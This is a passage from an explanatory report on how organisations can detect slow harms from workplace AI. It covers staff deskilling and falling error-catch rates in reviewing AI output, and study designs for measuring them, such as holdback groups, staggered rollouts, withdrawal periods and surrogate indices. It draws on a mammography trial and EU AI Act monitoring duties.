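| Changes approved unchanged | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Changes reworked within 30 days | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
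| Changes reworked within 90 days | 8% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Changes reworked within 365 days | 14% | Too early | Too early | 21% |
| Time to restore service, AI off | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |

Before deployment, the team records its baseline and agrees to act if the unaided score or the catch rate falls by at least 10 points. Setting the threshold in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away.

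At month 6, output is up by a quarter. Both scores have slipped by less than 10 points, which could easily be chance. The team keeps the agent and makes no changes. A trainer privately asks reviewers why they missed errors, and many say they no longer know the older code well.

By month 12, both scores have crossed the threshold. The rise in 90-day rework suggests that the agent hasn't become accurate enough to make up for weaker checking. The manager renews the contract for one year and gives every developer half a day a month to work without the agent, which takes about 3% of the team's time. A manager looking only at output would have signed for three years.

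At month 24, the unaided score has almost stopped falling. The practice may have helped, but there is no similar team without it for comparison. The catch rate has dropped again. If the share of changes with a serious fault stays at 5%, the escaped-error formula gives one escaped error a week at month 0, 2.8 at month 12 and almost four at month 24.

Shorter reviews may explain why practice wasn't enough. Before it had the agent, the team spent about 33 hours a week reviewing 100 changes, or about 20 minutes each. It now spends 22.5 hours on 150, or 9 minutes each. The manager restores the 20-minute average, which adds 27.5 hours of review a week, or about 2% of the team's time. The team also stops using the agent on payment code and caps output at 150 changes a week until the catch rate recovers.

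The 365-day rework figure confirms that work from the first year with AI needed more repairs, but the catch rate was a clear warning sign a year earlier.

### What has been tested, and what it costs

Research on checking AI is only weakly connected to everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of it as either conceptual or based on artificial tasks with stand-in measures. The costs below are illustrative estimates for the same 40-person team.

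| Indicator | Evidence so far | Staff hours a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided score | Researchers have used it in colonoscopy and in short experiments, but its value as a routine workplace warning is unproven | 200 |
| Seeded-error catch rate | Predicts covert-test results at an airport, but remains mostly a proposal for reviewing AI's work | 140 |
| Rework, fault survival and faults by quarter | Researchers have measured survival on GitHub, but its link to late failures is unproven | 60 |
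| Review time and approvals | Easy to record, but a poor guide to errors caught | 10 |
| Time to notice and time to restore service | Companies can time incidents and drills, but use as a warning of slow harm is only a proposal | 80 |

The total is 490 hours, or about 0.7% of the team's working time. Unaided tests take the most time because everyone has to stop ordinary work, while most of the time spent on seeded errors goes into writing convincing ones. A small company could start with those two tests and the rework records it already has.

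### Keeping test scores from becoming punishments

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake threats. This gives screeners a reason to memorise the test images or reject anything doubtful. Scoring individuals also requires much more data than monitoring a whole team.

Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. They found that it followed a standard formula:

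new reliability = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. About 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. By the formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 fake threats per screener, and 0.9 would take about 390. Decisions that affect someone's job need a reliability of at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9.

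Each developer in the scorecard sees four seeded errors a year. If code review needed as many tests as baggage screening, judging one developer at a reliability of 0.8 would take more than 40 years. The manager should therefore see only team totals, while each developer sees their own results and can ask for training. The team should agree on these rules before the baseline test, when nobody yet knows who will do badly.

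The hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied took similar precautions with its log of who had changed a treatment plan and why. Clinicians could see the log but management couldn't, staff could hide their names, and the hospital kept the data separate from performance records. The framework also calls for a way to overrule or switch off the AI without penalty. One administrator said, "If I'm responsible when AI fails, I need veto power without retaliation."

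Privacy can't be absolute where a mistake could kill someone. If a hospital suspects that a doctor can no longer find tumours, it has to investigate. It should use a separate assessment with enough cases to be fair, and let the doctor practise and retake it.

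## How can a study measure effects that take years to appear?

An employer can't tell from a fall in unaided scores alone whether AI caused it. To estimate AI's effect, a study has to compare people who use it with similar people who don't, or who have used it for less time. The study also has to run long enough for slow harms to appear, or include a way to predict them.

| Design | What it compares | What it can identify | What it can't identify |
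|---|---|---|---|
| Holdback group | People with AI and randomly chosen people who go without it for years | The total effect of adopting AI, including late harm | Which slow harm caused a difference |
| Staggered introduction | Sites that have AI and sites still waiting for it | Effects that appear before the last site starts | Effects slower than the rollout |
| Withdrawal period | People with long and short exposure, all with the AI off | Changes in the people, such as lost skill | Faults in work they have already finished |
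| Surrogate index | Several early measures, with and without AI | A predicted late effect, if its assumptions hold | Harm that the early measures don't reflect |

### Keeping some people without AI

A holdback group consists of people or teams who go without the AI for a time so that their employer can compare them with those who use it. Online platforms already use such groups. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of experiments a day but keeps some users out of all of them to measure the combined effect of its changes over a longer period. Collis used this group to study advertising over nine years.

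A company could choose 5% of its teams at random and give them the AI three years after everyone else. If AI raises output by 15% (an illustrative figure), the delay would reduce the company's output by less than 1% each year. In year three, comparing the two groups would show the combined effect of lost skill, repairs to old work and anything else AI had changed, good or bad. To separate these effects, the company would still need to test unaided performance and count faults in both groups.

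Facebook's users were unlikely to object to seeing fewer advertisements, but staff may well object to working without AI, as METR found when developers refused to take part in its second experiment. Some staff would probably use AI on their own phones, which would make the groups with and without AI more alike and hide part of the effect. Withholding AI from whole teams, rather than from individuals, at least reduces the chance that colleagues pass on what they learned from it.

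### Introducing it in stages

Many employers can't give AI to everyone at once, so they could draw lots to decide the order in which sites get it. Sites still waiting act as the comparison group. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and Sánchez describes one that tested AI in acute stroke care at four centres.

If the employer chooses the order instead, the comparison depends on the parallel trends assumption that the sites would have changed by the same amount without AI. The study of Cursor by He et al. relied on this assumption because each project chose its own adoption date. Choosing the order by lot makes the assumption much safer if there are enough sites.

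Suppliers keep replacing their AI models, and staggering the rollout can also help a study separate the effect of long exposure to AI from the effect of an upgrade. In any given month, the sites that have AI may all be using the same model but have had AI for different lengths of time.

A staggered rollout eventually leaves no comparison group. If three hospitals start using AI in January 2027, 2028 and 2029, the study has only two years to compare hospitals with and without it. A harm that takes three years to develop would appear after all three had switched. For the study to catch such a harm, the last hospital would have to wait much longer than most managers would like.

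### Switching it off for everyone

Google had a similar problem with advertisements. People who see many poor ads may learn to ignore all ads, which the company's researchers call ads blindness. An ordinary experiment shows group A the usual ads and group B a new selection, then compares clicks. But the new ads also change clicks directly, and this direct effect is often much larger than any gradual change in users' habits. The direct effect also varies with the season and with other updates, which can hide the gradual change completely.

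In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured long-term effects by comparing a treatment group and a control group after the treatment had ended. They first showed both groups the same ads to check that the groups behaved alike. They then ran the treatment, usually for about three months, and afterward showed both groups the same ads again. Any remaining difference in clicks therefore had to come from what users had learned during the treatment.

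This gave no answer until the end, so they added a second experiment. Each day, they picked a new random set of users who normally saw the usual ads and showed them the new ads for that day only. They compared these users with people who had seen the new ads for months, which let them measure the learning as it happened. For ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following an exponential curve like the one Caosun and Aral assume for skill.

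Google used these findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the change was good for both the business and users, whereas short tests might have favoured showing more ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, used the same results to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures.

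The same method could measure deskilling. An employer that gave its workers AI in a random order could switch it off for everyone for a few days and compare the work of people who have had it for three years with that of people who have had it for three months. A recent upgrade to the AI can't distort the comparison directly, because nobody is using it. Comparing these groups is also more informative than comparing the same person's work on days with and without AI, which mostly shows how much they depend on it now.

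The length of the withdrawal matters because a long-term user may be slow on the first morning simply from forgetting where the old forms are. After a month of unaided work, they may have regained much of the skill whose loss the study was trying to measure. Recording results daily would help separate a short adjustment from a lasting loss. Random exposure also matters because otherwise the people with three years of AI may just be older or keener on technology. The trial by Pedersen and colleagues included a withdrawal period but made no such comparison between lengths of exposure.

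An employer could also adapt Google's daily experiment to test oversight capacity. It could give a few people from the holdback group access to the AI for a day and assign them and some long-term users the same work, with planted errors. If the long-term users caught fewer errors, they might have become complacent. The newcomers would need some training first, or the test would partly measure how well people know the software.

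### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Even a well-designed study takes years if it has to wait for the late outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) predict that outcome from several early measures. Their method needs data from an experiment that has recorded only early results so far, and data from people whose early and late results are both known. The second dataset doesn't need to show whether people had the treatment.

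The researcher uses the second set to work out how well each early measure predicts the late outcome, then applies those weights to the people in the experiment. In the simplest case,

predicted late effect = w₁ × effect on measure 1 + w₂ × effect on measure 2 + …

where each w is the weight of that measure. Suppose, for illustration, that every extra 1% of output in the first year predicts 0.5% more output in year five, and every point lost on an unaided test predicts 0.8% less. AI raises first-year output by 16% and lowers the unaided score by 12 points. The index predicts a change of 8% − 9.6%, or a loss of 1.6%. An index that used only first-year output would have predicted a gain.

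Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, the programme had randomly assigned 4,405 people to receive its services and 1,040 to go without, and researchers had followed both groups for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results and tried to predict them from early quarterly measures of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They took the weights for these measures from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

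| Early data used | Gain in employment so far | Gain predicted by the index | Actual nine-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 4 quarters | 11.0 points | 4.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | 6.4 points |

An estimate based on the programme's first year would have overstated its lasting effect by more than two-thirds. The index gave a much closer estimate, but it required a year and a half of data.

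The method depends on surrogacy, the assumption that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. This is Ross Prentice's condition applied to several measures at once, which makes it more plausible but still uncertain. Without this assumption, six quarters of data from Riverside were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The method also requires comparability, which means the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues found a small but statistically clear violation of comparability in their own example, even though the prediction was good.

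*Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested the index more broadly, on nine long-running trials in development economics, and found that it understated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. This was probably in part because the early measures missed some of the treatment's effects. The index might understate slow harms in the same way.

AI at work is harder to study than job training because staff keep using AI every day, whereas a course ends. First-year measures therefore can't include the practice staff will miss in year four. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier surrogate studies dealt with short treatments, and proposes a method for continuing ones. Weights from the years before AI could also be badly wrong. Before AI, a junior lawyer who produced a lot of good work was probably learning a lot, so early output predicted later skill.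 With AI, the same output may predict much less, and nobody has yet followed AI users long enough to estimate new weights. A company that wants a reliable index in 2032 probably needs to start a holdback group now.

### Two years after the mammogram

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what a study can learn by waiting for the late outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest.

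*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results for two groups of about 40,000 women each. Radiologists did 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a 44% cut in workload, and found slightly more cancers with AI. An AI pilot with these results would look successful. But only one person read most of the mammograms in the AI group, and nobody could yet know whether this had led to missed cancers that would surface later.

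The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance that the AI would pass if the rate with it was no more than 20% higher than without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI passed. Screening also caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms were no more common with AI.

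The good early result held up in a trial that could have shown the opposite, which is strong evidence that a large saving in work needn't cause a slow harm. The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The difference between the groups, 82 such cancers against 93, could easily be chance, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes it as a 12% reduction.

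The trial didn't measure whether radiologists kept their skill. Its registry entry, Region Skane's *A Randomized, Single-blinded, Controlled Trial on the Efficacy of Mammography Screening*, lists one primary and nine secondary outcomes, and none is radiologists' unaided performance after using AI. The trial also randomised women rather than radiologists. If the same radiologists read mammograms from both groups, any loss of skill would also have worsened the comparison group's results, making the AI look better. There is no evidence that this happened, but the researchers could check whether unaided readings became less accurate over the 20 months of recruitment. Because those radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, finding no decline wouldn't show what happens to people who train with AI.

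### Why one clinic is too small

A study of lost skill also has to be large. The number of procedures it needs in each period, before and after AI, is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in the two periods. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, n is about 820.

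That assumes every procedure is independent, but two colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so the second adds less information. If each doctor does 43 procedures per period and the correlation between results from the same doctor is 0.02 (an assumed value), the study needs 1 + 42 × 0.02 = 1.84 times as many procedures.

| True fall in detection from 28.4% | Procedures per period, if independent | Procedures per period, if results cluster by doctor | Doctors at 43 procedures each |
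|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 820 | 1,500 | 35 |
| 3 points | 3,400 | 6,300 | 147 |
| 1 point | 31,600 | 58,100 | 1,351 |

Having the same few doctors do more procedures soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.02, one doctor's procedures, however many, provide less information than 50 independent ones. Detecting even the six-point fall would take at least 17 doctors, but the Polish centres had about five each. Following the same doctors throughout reduces this problem, because lasting differences between them cancel out. The study would then need between 820 and 1,500 procedures per period, but each Polish centre did only about 200 unaided procedures in three months. At that rate, a single centre would need at least a year of data from before AI was introduced and at least a year from after, and much else could change in that time.

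Adding a comparison group without AI raises the total again, to about 6,800 procedures (1,700 per group in each period), before allowing for clustering. A single clinic that sees no significant fall has therefore learned very little. Clinics need to pool their data, and some already can. Doctors at the clinics in the Norwegian trial record their colonoscopies in a national registry called Gastronet, which links each procedure to an anonymous doctor and clinic. If Gastronet also recorded whether the AI was on, researchers could track unaided detection across the country for years.

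Law firms and software companies have no equivalent. They are also less likely to share evidence that their staff are getting worse.

### Who has to keep watching?

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring after deployment, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Most coding and customer support assistants fall outside that class. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must monitor each system's operation, report serious incidents and assign competent, trained people to oversee it.

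These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices.

The Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to test staff with the AI off. A regulator could argue that the duty to appoint competent overseers includes checking that they stay competent, and that a provider can't show human oversight works without measuring what people catch. But a hospital could also decide that training certificates are enough. Incident reports wouldn't fill the gap, because a doctor who gradually finds fewer growths causes no single event to report. The system's logs wouldn't fill it either. Deployers may delete them after six months unless another rule or the system's purpose requires longer storage,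 so there might be no record of what caused a fault that surfaces in year three.

Drug regulators have much more experience with late harm. They assume trials before approval are too small and short to reveal every danger. In the EU, a company selling a new drug normally sends regulators a safety report every six months for the first two years, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Doctors and patients anywhere can report suspected side effects to shared databases, and regulators can order the company to run further studies.

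Those reports work best for rare and striking reactions, and work badly when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, because no individual doctor has reason to suspect the drug. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a three-year trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those taking a placebo. Lost skill would be similarly hard to spot from individual reports, since doctors miss some growths with or without AI. The most useful power to copy from drug regulation is therefore the power to order a long study with a comparison group, ideally before every hospital has switched to AI.
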